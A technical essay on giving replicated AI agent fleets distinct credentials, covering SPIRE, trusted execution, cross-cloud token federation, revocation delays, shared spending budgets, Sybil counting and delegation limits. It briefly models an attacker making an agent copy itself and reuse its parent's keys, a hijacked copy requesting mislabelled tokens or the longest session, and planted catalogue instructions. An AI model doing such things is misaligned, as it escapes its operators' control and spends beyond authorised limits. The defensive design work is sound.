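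The copy needs no secret in its image, but the certificate it receives already existed, and any other process on the machine with the same properties gets it too. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) lists typical selectors, the properties used for this matching, including service accounts, program paths and hashes of the software image. All copies of one deployment share these. With a single registration, the 50 copies on one server would share a certificate, while copies on other servers would have different keys under the same name.

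To separate the copies, the manufacturer can have the scheduler start each one with a unique label or user account, and register that label or account in advance. Each copy then needs its own registration, including every copy that autoscaling adds. The separation also depends on the scheduler never giving two copies the same label or account, because SPIRE checks only that it is present, not that it is unique.

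Each copy can also run in its own virtual machine. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, documentation from a company that sells such isolation, explains that SPIRE's usual one node agent per machine does not suit this setup, so each virtual machine needs its own attestation. The operator must take the snapshot before attestation, or every clone will start with the same node credential. SPIRE's join tokens, which a machine can use when no cloud company can vouch for it, handle cloning better than refresh tokens do. A join token expires on first use, so if two clones have the same one, the server admits the first and refuses the second.

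### Evidence from a trusted execution environment

SPIRE relies on the machine's operating system to provide accurate information about processes. A trusted execution environment reduces that reliance. The processor isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, computes a measurement (a hash of the software loaded into the isolated area) and signs a report that contains it. The issuer can check that the processor is genuine and that the measurement matches software the issuer has approved.

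Every copy of the purchasing software has the same measurement, so a report containing only a measurement could have come from any copy, and someone could replay an old report. To prevent replay, the issuer sends a nonce that the environment must include in the signed report. The nonce shows that the report is recent, but the supplier still cannot tell which copy produced a later order. Each copy therefore creates a key pair inside its environment after it starts and includes the public key in the report. The issuer grants the credential to that key alone. Later signatures made with the matching private key come from the environment that made the report, provided that the software inside has not exported the private key.

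In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme to reliably distinguish thousands of structurally identical agents. It includes a hash of the model and measurements of the agent's behaviour. They correctly point out that SPIFFE identifies the running container and not the model's weights, but every copy has the same hash, and similar copies may also behave alike. Their scheme, too, relies on a private key to separate two copies, and the key's holder must be unable to duplicate it. The design leaves out trusted execution hardware so that it can run anywhere.

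In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a fresh challenge to get evidence of an agent's present condition, such as its context and workload, because a signed credential describes the agent as it was when the issuer signed it. In tests on a public blockchain network, delays were on the order of seconds, which would suit a check at the start of an order better than one before each tool call. The challenge can expose an agent that misreports its condition, but two copies with the same key can each answer their own challenge.

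The methods differ in how finely they divide a fleet. Suppose the 500 copies in cloud A run on ten servers, with 50 on each.

| Source of the copies' keys | Different keys among 500 copies | What the supplier can single out |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot | 1 | The fleet |
| A hardware module in each server | 10 | A server |
| SPIRE, one registration for the deployment | 10 | A server |
| SPIRE, one registration per copy | 500 | A copy, if the scheduler's labels are correct |
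| A separate trusted execution environment for each copy, with a key made after the start | 500 | A copy |

### An agent that copies itself

In the cases so far, the operator makes the copies, but an attacker may also instruct an agent to copy itself and give the duplicate its keys. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in a security design for agents that contact each other. A central registry, called the Provider, lists every agent with its user, device, network address and public keys. Only users whom an outside service has verified as human may register agents. Before agent B can contact agent A, the Provider must give B a one-time key that A's user supplied in advance. A and B use this key to set up an encrypted token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.

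A duplicate cannot register itself, so it continues with its parent's identity, keys and tokens. Syros and colleagues count this as protection, because the duplicate can do no more than its parent was allowed to. Parent and duplicate also share one limit on requests. If agent A's user allows agent B 15 one-time keys and each token is good for ten requests, B and all its duplicates can make 150 requests in total before A's user has to approve more. With agents on different continents, the overhead was 0.165 seconds on tasks that took at least 28 seconds.

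The paper does not discuss how a duplicate affects attribution. A's records attribute every request to B, and A's user cannot block the duplicate without blocking B. SAGA rejects a token presented with the wrong agent's key, but the duplicate has the right key. The Provider would not detect the duplicate either, because it takes no part in the conversation after the token has been set up. SAGA was designed for personal devices and assumes that a user runs one instance of an agent on each device. For the purchasing fleet, the manufacturer would have to register 1,000 agents, and a scheduler that registered new ones automatically would remove the human check that the protection depends on.

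### A hardware key for each task

Ganesan, an independent researcher, combines several of these methods in a design dated November 2026. It is modelled on the passkey, a private key that a person's phone or laptop keeps for one website and uses only after the person approves. A separate program called the Agent Authenticator keeps the keys in secure hardware, with one key for each agent and service. A person uses a passkey to sign a mandate that sets out what the agent may do. The authenticator then signs routine requests within the mandate by itself, but requires the person's approval for risky ones.

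Services use a four-level scale to learn how well the hardware protects a key. Software keys are level 0, and cloud workload identity by itself reaches level 1. A TPM reaches level 2, and level 3 requires a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code. In the cloud, a credential lasts for one task. When work moves from a laptop to the cloud, the new copy gets a new credential under a narrower mandate, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop.

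The design also includes a check meant to detect clones. Each signed statement includes a counter that must increase, and a service that receives a lower or repeated number treats the credential as cloned and revokes it. If a snapshot contains a software key and a counter at 41, copies A and B will both send 42, and the service will revoke the key when it receives the second. As with refresh tokens, the service cannot determine which copy is legitimate, so both lose access. An agent that was never copied could also have its credential revoked if it sends several statements at once and they arrive out of order. If two copies on one machine use the same authenticator, they share a counter that always increases, so the service does not detect the second copy.

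In that case the authenticator itself has to separate them. It signs only for processes it started and their descendants, but Ganesan acknowledges that this is a software check, which an administrator of the machine can defeat, and that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process asked for a signature. The cloud version has a similar weakness because it releases a key to an environment with the expected measurement, which all copies have, so the key service must also release each key only once. Ganesan has not built the full system and reports no measurements of it. The argument that it would have blocked or contained five real attacks rests on Ganesan's reading of the incident reports.

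### Keeping credentials in a broker

A broker is a program outside the agent that holds its credentials and adds them to outgoing requests. The draft standard by Kasselman and colleagues already requires that the language model never have access to credentials, and a broker is one way to comply. A broker also solves the refresh-token problem, because only the broker exchanges R1 and all copies use the resulting access. But if the manufacturer runs a broker in each of its three clouds, each broker needs its own refresh token, or the brokers will cancel one another's tokens.

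A broker must authenticate the copies before it can separate them. HashiCorp's *Authenticate to Vault using the SPIFFE auth method with SPIRE* shows how Vault, a widely used store for secrets, can recognise its callers by the identities that SPIRE gives them. If all the purchasing copies share one SPIFFE identity, Vault receives the same name from each. To tell them apart, the broker needs a separate key or private connection for each copy, a record from the scheduler linking that key or connection to the copy it started, and notification when a copy stops or resumes from a snapshot. To limit each copy separately, it also needs to know the copy's grant and current order.

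Even then, the supplier may see only the broker, not which copy placed the order. Ganesan points out that secrets in a vault are still bearer tokens, and in the Agent Authenticator design, actions that use an older token through a broker can rate no higher than level 1. The broker can request a separate token for each copy if the supplier's issuer supports this. Otherwise, only the manufacturer's logs link an order to copy 217, and the supplier has to ask the manufacturer for that information.

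It is still difficult to tie a credential to a single copy when an agent forks inside one process. If the operator splits a conversation into two branches, both use the same connection to the broker, and neither SPIRE nor a hardware key detects the split. Only the program that runs the agent can distinguish the branches, and it would have to open a separate connection for each and keep each from using the other's.

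## How one cloud comes to accept an agent from another

Copy 217 of the purchasing agent runs in cloud A and has a credential that no other copy can use. It needs stock records that the manufacturer keeps in cloud B, but cloud B does not recognise cloud A's credentials. Administrators used to create an account for the agent in cloud B and store the account's key in cloud A, so every copy shared the same long-lived secret. Workload identity federation removes the stored key. An administrator configures cloud B once to trust cloud A's issuer, and each copy then authenticates with an identity that this issuer has signed.

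The method is older than AI agents. Avirneni describes how build systems, which test and release new software, use it in place of the cloud keys they used to keep in their settings. More recently, AWS began to issue signed identity tokens that programs in its cloud can present to other cloud companies and outside services (AWS, 2025).

### From identity token to session

1. An administrator in cloud B registers cloud A's issuer and writes a rule that sets out which subjects may enter and what they may do.
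2. Copy 217 asks cloud A for an identity token. It needs no stored secret, because cloud A has its own evidence (attestation) of what is running there.
3. Cloud A returns a signed token that contains the issuer, the subject, an expiry time and the audience, meaning the service for which the token is intended.
4. The copy sends the token to cloud B. Cloud B verifies the signature with the public keys that cloud A's issuer publishes, and checks the issuer, audience, subject and expiry time.
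5. Cloud B issues a session credential of its own. AWS returns temporary keys for a role, which is a named set of permissions, while Google Cloud returns an access token.
6. The copy reads the stock records with the session credential. It does not present an identity token again until it needs a new session.

Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* includes a decoded token for a program in Google's cloud that calls a Claude model. The issuer is Google's account service, the audience is Anthropic's API, and the subject is a long number that identifies a Google service account. Every copy of the program that runs under this account gets the same subject.

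The audience check stops a service from reusing a token it has received. If copy 217 sends the supplier a token, the supplier cannot use it to enter cloud B, because the token has the wrong audience.

The subject check matters most when many customers share an issuer, as they do with Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that works in Slack channels. According to Anthropic's *Federated cloud access*, the agent accesses its customers' clouds with a token valid for ten minutes, and all tokens for AWS have the same audience. A customer that checked everything except the subject would therefore admit another company's agent. Anthropic requires customers to check the subject, which identifies the organisation and the agent but not the individual copy. Its console can test this check for a customer's gateway, but customers who connect AWS or Google Cloud have to test it themselves.

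### How the session outlives the identity token

An identity token from AWS lasts five minutes by default, according to AWS's *Getting started with outbound identity federation*. The session that another cloud gives in exchange for the token often lasts much longer. When AWS accepts a token from another provider, the session it gives lasts one hour by default, according to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*.

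Suppose copy 217 gets a five-minute identity token at 10:00 and immediately exchanges it for a one-hour session in cloud B. At 10:01 the manufacturer revokes the agent at its home issuer in cloud A. The identity token expires at 10:05, but the session continues until 11:00, 59 minutes after the revocation, because cloud B doesn't recheck the agent's identity during the session. To end it sooner, somebody has to notify cloud B or change the agent's access there.

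At one call every two seconds, copy 217 can make 1,770 calls in those 59 minutes. If all 500 copies in cloud A had opened sessions at 10:00 and used them for all their calls, the total would be 885,000.

The delay can be slightly longer than the session, because revocation may stop the home issuer from signing new tokens without cancelling those it has already signed. A copy that received a token just before revocation at 10:01 could wait almost five minutes and then exchange it for an hour-long session, so its access would end at about 11:06. The maximum delay is the lifetime of the identity token plus the lifetime of the session, here 65 minutes. Cutting the identity token's lifetime to one minute would only reduce this to 61 minutes. AWS allows identity tokens of up to an hour and sessions of up to 12 hours, so the longest settings would give a maximum delay of 13 hours.

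Some services base the session's maximum length on the identity token's lifetime. Google Cloud's *Token types* says that with direct access, where Google Cloud gives permissions to the outside identity itself, the resulting token expires when the identity token does. The outside identity can instead obtain a token for a Google service account. That token lasts an hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it. Under OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, which covers access for OpenAI's coding agent, the session ends no later than the identity token. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* allows a session to last up to twice the identity token's remaining lifetime. The table applies these rules to the same five-minute token.

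| Service that accepts the token | Session ends | Time after revocation at 10:01 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, default session | 11:00 | 59 minutes |
| Google Cloud, through a service account | 11:00 | 59 minutes |
| Google Cloud, direct access | 10:05 | 4 minutes |
| OpenAI, if the rule allows at least five minutes | 10:05 | 4 minutes |
| Anthropic, default rule | 10:10 | 9 minutes |

Microsoft's *Important considerations and restrictions for federated identity credentials* explains how Entra ID checks an outside token but gives no lifetime for the access token it issues in return. If Entra ID's usual default of one hour applies, the delay is again 59 minutes.

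Google Cloud cannot revoke either of its tokens in the table, although it can revoke an access token it issued to a person. It also has a newer type of token for agents with their own Google identity. That token can be bound to a certificate, but it lasts an hour by default and Google Cloud cannot revoke it either.

AWS already limits some sessions in this way. *GetWebIdentityToken* lists an error for a program that requests an identity token lasting longer than the program's own session. For SAML statements, the home issuer can set the latest time a session may end, according to AWS's text in *AWS.STS*, the documentation of the aws-elixir client library. The exchange for newer identity tokens has no equivalent limit. An operator can have its copies request 15-minute sessions, but an administrator cannot set the role's maximum below one hour, so a hijacked copy can still request the full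 hour.

Shorter sessions make the fleet depend more on its home issuer. With one-hour sessions, the 500 copies in cloud A need 500 exchanges an hour. With five-minute sessions, they need 6,000, or fewer than two a second, which is a modest load. The bigger problem is that if the home issuer fails, every copy loses access to cloud B within five minutes. Anthropic's client software tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires and, if the exchange fails, keeps using the old one for roughly 90 seconds, which is enough for a brief network fault but not for a long outage.

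A gateway can avoid the separate session by checking the identity token directly. When a customer disconnects Claude Tag from a gateway, Claude stops using it at once, and any token already issued expires within ten minutes. When a customer removes an AWS role, Claude stops using it within about a minute, but the AWS credentials remain valid for up to an hour. Neither the model nor the isolated environment where its code runs ever has those credentials, so the remaining risk is that somebody steals them from Anthropic's proxy. To get the gateway's shorter delay, the customer has to run the gateway and keep the credentials for the systems behind it.

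### Which copies a subject rule admits

An administrator in cloud B could write one rule for each copy. Microsoft's standard rules require an exact match on the subject, without wildcards, and allow at most 20 rules per application, so the 500 copies in cloud A would need 25 registered applications. A new rule also takes time to reach all of Microsoft's servers, and a token exchange may still fail several minutes after the rule is created. If autoscaling starts a copy for a single ten-minute order, the rule might not work for much of that time. Microsoft's *Flexible federated identity credentials (preview)* describes a newer type of rule that matches patterns and is partly meant to address these scaling limits.

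A wildcard rule needs no change when the fleet grows. OpenAI allows an asterisk at the end of a subject, so `purchasing-*` would match copy 217 and any purchasing copy that the scheduler starts tomorrow. It would also match 400 copies that a faulty scheduler starts in a loop, test copies that somebody forgot to shut down, and an intruder's program with a matching name. Cloud B compares each name with the pattern but does not check how many copies the manufacturer meant to run, so in effect anyone who can start a process with a matching identity in cloud A can enter cloud B.

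An exact rule does the same if the copies share a subject, as they do when they run under one Google service account. OpenAI's documentation explicitly supports replicas of a program acting as one user or service account. Neither type of rule limits the number of copies, so the manufacturer has to do that in its scheduler.

One rule for each grant would suit the purchasing fleet better. The 20 buyers have each delegated a product line, so the fleet would need 20 rules, which is just within Microsoft's limit for one application. In OpenAI's system, disabling a rule also revokes the tokens issued through it, so the manufacturer could disable the rule for valves and leave the other 19 product lines working. An ordinary edit to the rule would not revoke tokens already issued, which remain valid until they expire.

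With exact subjects, however, copies that share a rule must also share a subject, so cloud B cannot use the subject to tell them apart. Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how an administrator can avoid this by copying up to 50 extra fields from the outside token and giving permissions to every identity with a particular value in one of them. The subject remains separate and appears in the log. The manufacturer could put the copy's identifier in the subject and the product line in another field, as in the layered credential for the valve order.

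Cloud A then has to ensure that the extra fields are correct. AWS lets a program choose labels to add when it requests an identity token. If cloud B grants permissions based on the label `product-line`, a hijacked valve copy could request a token labelled `paint`, unless the manufacturer has restricted the labels each copy may use.

Rules can also outlast the programs they were written for. Microsoft's *Mutable subjects in federated identity credentials* (2026) uses the example of GitLab, a service for storing and building code. By default, a GitLab token's subject begins with the project's path, such as `acme-group/billing-service`. If the owner renames or deletes the project and somebody else acquires the path, the new project's token may match the old rule. GitLab now refuses to issue tokens for a path that previously belonged to another project that was deleted or renamed. It also lets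 projects use a permanent number in the subject. Anthropic similarly recommends matching a Google service account's number as well as its email address, because Google never reuses the number.

This problem would grow quickly if each copy had its own rule. If every copy in cloud A handled a single ten-minute order, the manufacturer would have to delete 3,000 old rules an hour. Any rule it missed could admit a later copy that the scheduler had given the same name.

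### Two SPIFFE domains that exchange keys

With SPIFFE, a service can accept an outside agent's certificate without issuing a session credential. The manufacturer's trust domain might be `maker.example` and the supplier's `supplier.example`. Each domain has a trust bundle, the set of public keys that verify identities from that domain. Avirneni explains that two domains can federate by exchanging bundles, without a central authority.

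1. Administrators configure each domain's SPIRE server to fetch the other domain's bundle, and to fetch it again regularly so that it includes new keys.
2. Each server passes the outside bundle to the programs that need it.
3. Copy 217 connects to the supplier's ordering service, and each side presents its certificate.
4. The ordering service finds `maker.example` in the copy's identifier and verifies the certificate with that domain's bundle. The copy verifies the supplier's certificate in the same way.
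5. The ordering service applies its own rules to decide what the copy may do.

The supplier accepts the manufacturer's keys only for names in `maker.example`, so a dishonest manufacturer could not issue an identity in the supplier's domain. The bundle lets the supplier verify all 1,000 copies and any others that the manufacturer starts, because it doesn't list individual agents. The supplier still needs subject rules to decide which agents may place orders.

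A copy that can no longer renew its certificate cannot open new connections after the certificate expires. The supplier could block new connections sooner by removing the manufacturer's bundle, but that would also shut out the invoice checker and every other program in `maker.example`.

The session problem remains when a program uses SPIFFE to access a cloud provider's own service. Avirneni shows how a program can present its SPIFFE identity to AWS as a signed token, under a rule that names one exact identifier. AWS then issues temporary credentials that follow AWS's session lifetime, regardless of how long the SPIFFE identity lasts.

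### Token exchange and the identity assertion grant

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) is a standard that defines a general method for using one token to obtain another. The client sends an issuer a token it already has and specifies the service it needs to reach. If the issuer accepts the old token, it returns a new one for that service. The standard covers both impersonation and delegation.

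Google Cloud uses this standard for federation, AWS has its own command, and Anthropic uses a different OAuth exchange. The choice of protocol does not remove the 59-minute problem. The exchange happens once, and the standard does not require the issuer of the new token to withdraw it when somebody revokes the old one.

The identity assertion grant, which the IETF is still drafting, applies token exchange to two business applications that use the same login server. Suppose the buyer signs in to both the purchasing application and the supplier's service through her employer's issuer, but the supplier has a separate issuer for access to its ordering service. The purchasing application sends proof of her login to her employer's issuer and asks for a short-lived signed assertion addressed to the supplier's issuer. The employer's issuer checks whether company policy allows this connection and,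 if so, returns the assertion. The application then presents the assertion to the supplier's issuer and receives an access token for the ordering service.

The buyer does not have to approve the connection on a separate consent screen, and her employer has a record of it. If the employer dismisses her or stops using the agent, it can refuse the next assertion, but this does not cancel an access token that the supplier has already issued. If the supplier also issues a refresh token, the agent could continue for much longer without returning to the employer's issuer. The grant is a poor fit for an unattended fleet because it starts from a person's login.

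Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, recommends this approach, which Okta promotes as Cross App Access. Kolhe leads product strategy for Okta's AI agent business. The recommendation is based mainly on the August 2025 breach of Salesloft Drift.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift was an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses used it to assess potential customers and gave it OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. An attacker stole these tokens and used them to export data. Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

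The breach involved stolen tokens, not replicated agents, but it is relevant to a fleet because many organisations had separately given access to one integration, and revoking that access involved more than one company.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the advisory from Google's group, gives the main dates. The security company Field Effect reports when Salesloft confirmed the breach, and Kolhe reports when Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, received notice.

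| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Earliest known misuse of the Salesforce tokens |
| 9 | The attacker uses other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 | Misuse of the Salesforce tokens continues until at least this date |
| 19 | Salesloft confirms the breach |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 23 | Cloudflare receives notice |
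| 26 | Google's group publishes its advisory |
| 28 | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens and reports that it has revoked them |

Kolhe argues that the 700 organisations checked the tokens in isolation and had no shared way to learn of a revocation. This is only partly convincing for the Salesforce tokens. Those customers all used the same platform, so Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke all the tokens on one day. Most of the delay came earlier, in the 12 days between the first known misuse and the revocation. Cloudflare did not learn that it had to investigate until three days after the revocation, but that delay does not show that the revoked tokens still worked.

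The email tokens support Kolhe's argument better. They gave access to Google's systems, and still worked there after the revocation at Salesforce. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Eight days after the Salesforce revocation, and 19 days after the attacker had used the email tokens, Google reported that those tokens had been revoked. The manufacturer would face the same difficulty if it revoked its fleet's access in cloud B but had no record of the sessions its copies had opened in cloud C. It needs a list of every issuer that has given its copies credentials, including credentials obtained in exchange for others.

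Such a list would still omit credentials that an intruder found in the data. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker searched the exported records for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. According to Kolhe, Cloudflare's exposed data included 104 of its own API tokens. Revoking Drift's access did not cancel any of these, so affected customers had to find and replace them separately.

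## How much authority many copies hold together

Suppose the manufacturer limits each purchasing credential to $100 a day. The human buyer had one credential, so this limited her total spending. If each of the 1,000 copies has its own credential, the fleet can spend $100,000 a day without breaking the rule. Separate credentials let the supplier block a single copy, but they also make the fleet's total allowance under any per-credential limit grow with the number of copies.

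### Limits that grow with the fleet

The total is even larger if copies are short-lived. Suppose the scheduler starts a new copy for every ten-minute order, and each copy gets its own credential with a new $100 allowance. At 6,000 orders an hour, the fleet would use 144,000 credentials a day, with a combined limit of $14.4 million.

Rate limits have the same weakness. A supplier might allow each credential 60 requests a minute to protect itself from runaway programs. If 1,000 copies each use their own credential to send 30 requests a minute, the supplier refuses none of them, even though the fleet sends 30,000 a minute.

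A cap on each payment does not limit the total either. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, includes a sample rule that lets an invoice-paying agent pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 at a time if a risk score is below 70. If 1,000 copies each made one such payment, they would pay out up to 5 million. The guidance also recommends monitoring for unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in payments to a new supplier, but the alarm may come after the money has gone.

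*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a ceiling for each action, above which a person must approve it, and a ceiling on the total, because many small actions can add up to a large loss. Where several agents use the same vendor's model, it recommends monitoring the total across all of them, because one update from the vendor could change how they all behave at once. Copies of one deployment are an extreme case, since they share their instructions as well as their model.

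Enforcing a total limit requires a record of what the fleet has already spent. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, accordingly defines permission as a function of the agent, the transaction and the current state of the system. A signed token that the supplier checks without consulting another system contains no running total. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), the OpenID Foundation white paper discussed earlier, suggests credentials valid for a fixed number of operations, to limit the damage if revocation comes late. But whoever accepts such a credential has to keep the count. If three services accept it and count separately, it can be used for three times as many operations.

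### Sharing one budget

Suppose the manufacturer sets a budget of $10,000 a day for the whole fleet. If it divides this equally, each copy gets $10. Then no copy can make a $25 purchase, even if the fleet has spent nothing all day.

Alternatively, all copies can draw on one central counter. Zhou and Zhang explain that the counter must check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if $40 is left, two copies can each read that balance, place a $25 order, and together overspend by $10. With a reservation, the first copy takes $25 and the counter rejects the second copy's order.

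If the order fails, the counter returns the money. If the supplier doesn't reply, the copy cannot tell whether the order went through, so the money has to stay reserved until somebody finds out. Conventional software handles this by repeating the request with the same identifier, so the supplier can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting the order in two, and the new requests will have different identifiers. The manufacturer could guard against this by reserving money for the whole task, so that a copy cannot get another $25 for the same valves while the first order is unresolved.

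The load on a central counter would be small, at fewer than two orders a second. Its drawback is that every purchase depends on a connection to it. A third method reduces this dependence by lending part of the budget to a local counter in each cloud, which asks for more when it runs low. The central counter treats the loans as spent until the local counters return them, which maintains the condition

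money spent + outstanding loans ≤ $10,000.

| Method | Delay for a purchase | If cloud C loses its connection | Possible overspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | A round trip to the counter | Copies in C stop buying | None, if copies stop when the counter does not answer |
| Fixed share for each copy | None | Each copy in C can still spend its $10 | None |
| Shares lent to each cloud | A local check, and sometimes a wait for a new loan | Copies in C can spend what is left of its loan | None, unless the central counter lends the same money twice |

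The last risk arises when a cloud stops responding. If cloud C has $800 left when it loses its connection, the central counter can leave that money unused or lend it to cloud A. If it lends the money to A, the fleet could overspend by $800, because the copies in C may still be buying. An expiry time on each loan prevents this. If C's loan expires at 14:00, its local counter stops allowing purchases then, and the central counter lends the money again slightly later, to allow for differences between clocks.

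An operator might prefer to let copies continue when they cannot reach a central counter. The copies would then rely on the last balance they received. If that balance was $6,000, the copies in a cut-off cloud could overspend by $6,000. This may be acceptable for a rate limit, where a brief excess does little harm, but it is harder to justify for money.

The manufacturer has to run the counter itself, because each supplier sees only its own orders. A $10,000 limit at each of five suppliers would allow $50,000 in total. The counter controls only the purchases that pass through it, so a copy with a credential that works directly at the supplier can order without a reservation. This is another reason to keep credentials in a broker.

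### Rules that count heads

Many companies require a second person to approve a large payment, so that one dishonest or careless employee cannot send it alone. This is an example of separation of duties. Suppose the manufacturer requires two approvals for orders above $5,000, and its software checks only that they come from different identifiers. Copy 218 can then approve an order from copy 217. Both identifiers are genuine, but the copies have the same operator, model and instructions.

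Votes and reputation scores are open to the same error. If a marketplace ranks suppliers by their number of satisfied customers and all 1,000 copies rate the same supplier, one customer counts as 1,000. This can happen by accident. When somebody does it deliberately, it is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many invented identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) trace the classical form to Douceur (2002). In their example, identities A, B and C all report good experiences with D, but a single agent controls all four. Another agent that checks D's reputation finds what look like three independent recommendations.

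Reid and colleagues also cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only around 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person. A vote that counted agents would therefore be a poor measure of how many people agreed. The ratio does not prove manipulation, since one person may have good reasons to run many agents.

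The report suggests binding every agent to a responsible human principal whom other agents and services can see. A reputation system could then count all ratings from one principal as one. To stop people from registering as several principals, an issuer would give each person at most one root credential. Issuers could check identity documents, phone numbers or credit cards, but these checks are hard to scale. Participation is also voluntary on the open internet, and self-hosted agents often have no issuer. Binding would not stop an attacker who takes over other people's agents, because those agents would still have different principals. For such attacks, Reid and colleagues suggest looking for groups of accounts that behave alike.

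Even with reliable binding, each rule has to specify which principals it counts. Two buyers at the manufacturer count as two people when approving a payment, but as one customer in a marketplace's ranking of suppliers.

### When one copy can check another

Replacing human approvers with copies makes a check weaker if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of bad orders. Two independent reviewers would both miss 0.25%, or 25 in 10,000. Two copies that always make the same mistakes would miss 500. For cases in between, if *p* is the chance that one reviewer misses a bad order and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

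*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 260 bad orders get through, ten times as many as with independent reviewers. An operator can estimate the correlation by giving both reviewers the same set of known bad orders.

How independent a check needs to be depends on the fault it is meant to catch. A model's output varies partly by chance, so a second copy with a fresh context may catch a slip made by the first. It is less likely to catch an error that comes from the model's training or from instructions the copies share, so catching those errors calls for a different model or a person. If the error comes from an instruction planted in a catalogue entry, the second copy must not rely on that entry. For the order of 10,000 valves, an ordinary program that compared the quantity with the stock records would have been a better check than another copy.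 If an intruder controls the server that both copies run on, only a reviewer on another system can help.

Copies can also lose their independence by talking to each other. Reid and colleagues report research in which one persuasive hostile agent joined a debate among agents and reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An operator that uses several copies as reviewers should therefore have each one record its decision before seeing the others' reasons.

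### Delegation and narrowing

A copy can pass work to other agents. Suppose copy 217 asks copy 301 to collect prices from suppliers. An OAuth token that names both the valve buyer and the agent using it can also record this delegation. The token's actor claim identifies copy 301, and a second actor claim nested inside it can identify copy 217. The supplier can then see who delegated to whom.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that recording the chain does not limit what each agent in it may do. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance therefore requires that permissions never expand from one step to the next, and recommends that they narrow. For example, the buyer may read catalogues, view contracts and place orders. She allows copy 217 to read catalogues and order valves, and copy 217 allows copy 301 only to read catalogues.

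South describes two ways to narrow permissions. With token exchange, copy 217 asks the issuer for a weaker token to give to copy 301. The issuer stays in control, but each delegation takes an extra request. The alternative is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. The best-known design of this type is macaroons, from 2014. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a key and a text. It is infeasible to work out the key from the tag.

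Suppose the supplier issues a macaroon for approval 14 and keeps a secret key *K*. It computes the first tag, and later holders add restrictions:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "approval 14")

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "valves only")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "before 18:00")

Each holder passes on the list of restrictions and only the newest tag. An agent that receives *t*₂ can add another restriction by using *t*₂ as the key for the next tag. It cannot remove "before 18:00", because it would need *t*₁, which it cannot calculate from *t*₂. When the agent presents the macaroon, the supplier uses *K* to recompute the chain, compares the result with the tag it received, and checks that the request meets every restriction.

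This limits each agent but not the number of agents. Copy 217 could add the restriction "orders under $100" and give the resulting macaroon to ten sub-agents, all of which could then place orders. The supplier took no part in the delegation, so it cannot know how many agents have the macaroon. A restriction such as "charge to budget 14" would help if the supplier had to reserve money from the manufacturer's shared counter before accepting an order, but the supplier could then no longer do the check offline.

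Token exchange has a similar problem if the issuer checks only that each new token is no stronger than the old one. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. Neither exceeds its permission, but together they buy two. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends limiting the number of steps in a delegation chain, but this doesn't limit the number of agents. If each agent may start ten others and the chain may have three steps, the last step alone can contain 1,000 agents.

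### What Bounded Agents proves

Muruaga proposes a gateway that keeps a record of each session and checks every action before it reaches a tool. The gateway runs outside the language model, so a planted instruction cannot switch it off. Muruaga proves two results about this design, one about budgets and one about combinations of actions.

For the first result, the operator scores every resource from 0 to 1 for the damage its misuse could cause. Each agent has a ceiling, and its actions use up part of it. An agent can reach a resource only if its permissions include the resource and the score is no higher than what remains of its ceiling. Under the theorem, an agent can never reach a resource that the agent before it in the chain could not. This assumes that permissions and ceilings never grow along the chain, that everything a parent has already used counts against its sub-agent's ceiling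 from the start, and that each resource has the same score for every agent. In Muruaga's illustrative figures, a shared team document scores 0.40 and a customer record 0.72. By default, each agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's. If the first agent has an unused ceiling of 1, its sub-agent gets 0.7 and can reach the document but not the customer record.

The theorem compares agents only along a single chain, so it does not limit the total authority of several sub-agents with the same parent. If ten sub-agents each received a separate ceiling of 0.7, every chain would satisfy the theorem, although the ceilings would add up to 7. Limiting their total requires a counter that all ten share.

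The second result concerns actions that are harmless alone but harmful together, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an email outside the company. The operator lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair, no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome, because the first action is already in the record when an agent attempts the second. The proof assumes that the list is complete and stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway checks actions one at a time. Without the last assumption, two agents could each perform half of a forbidden pair at the same moment.

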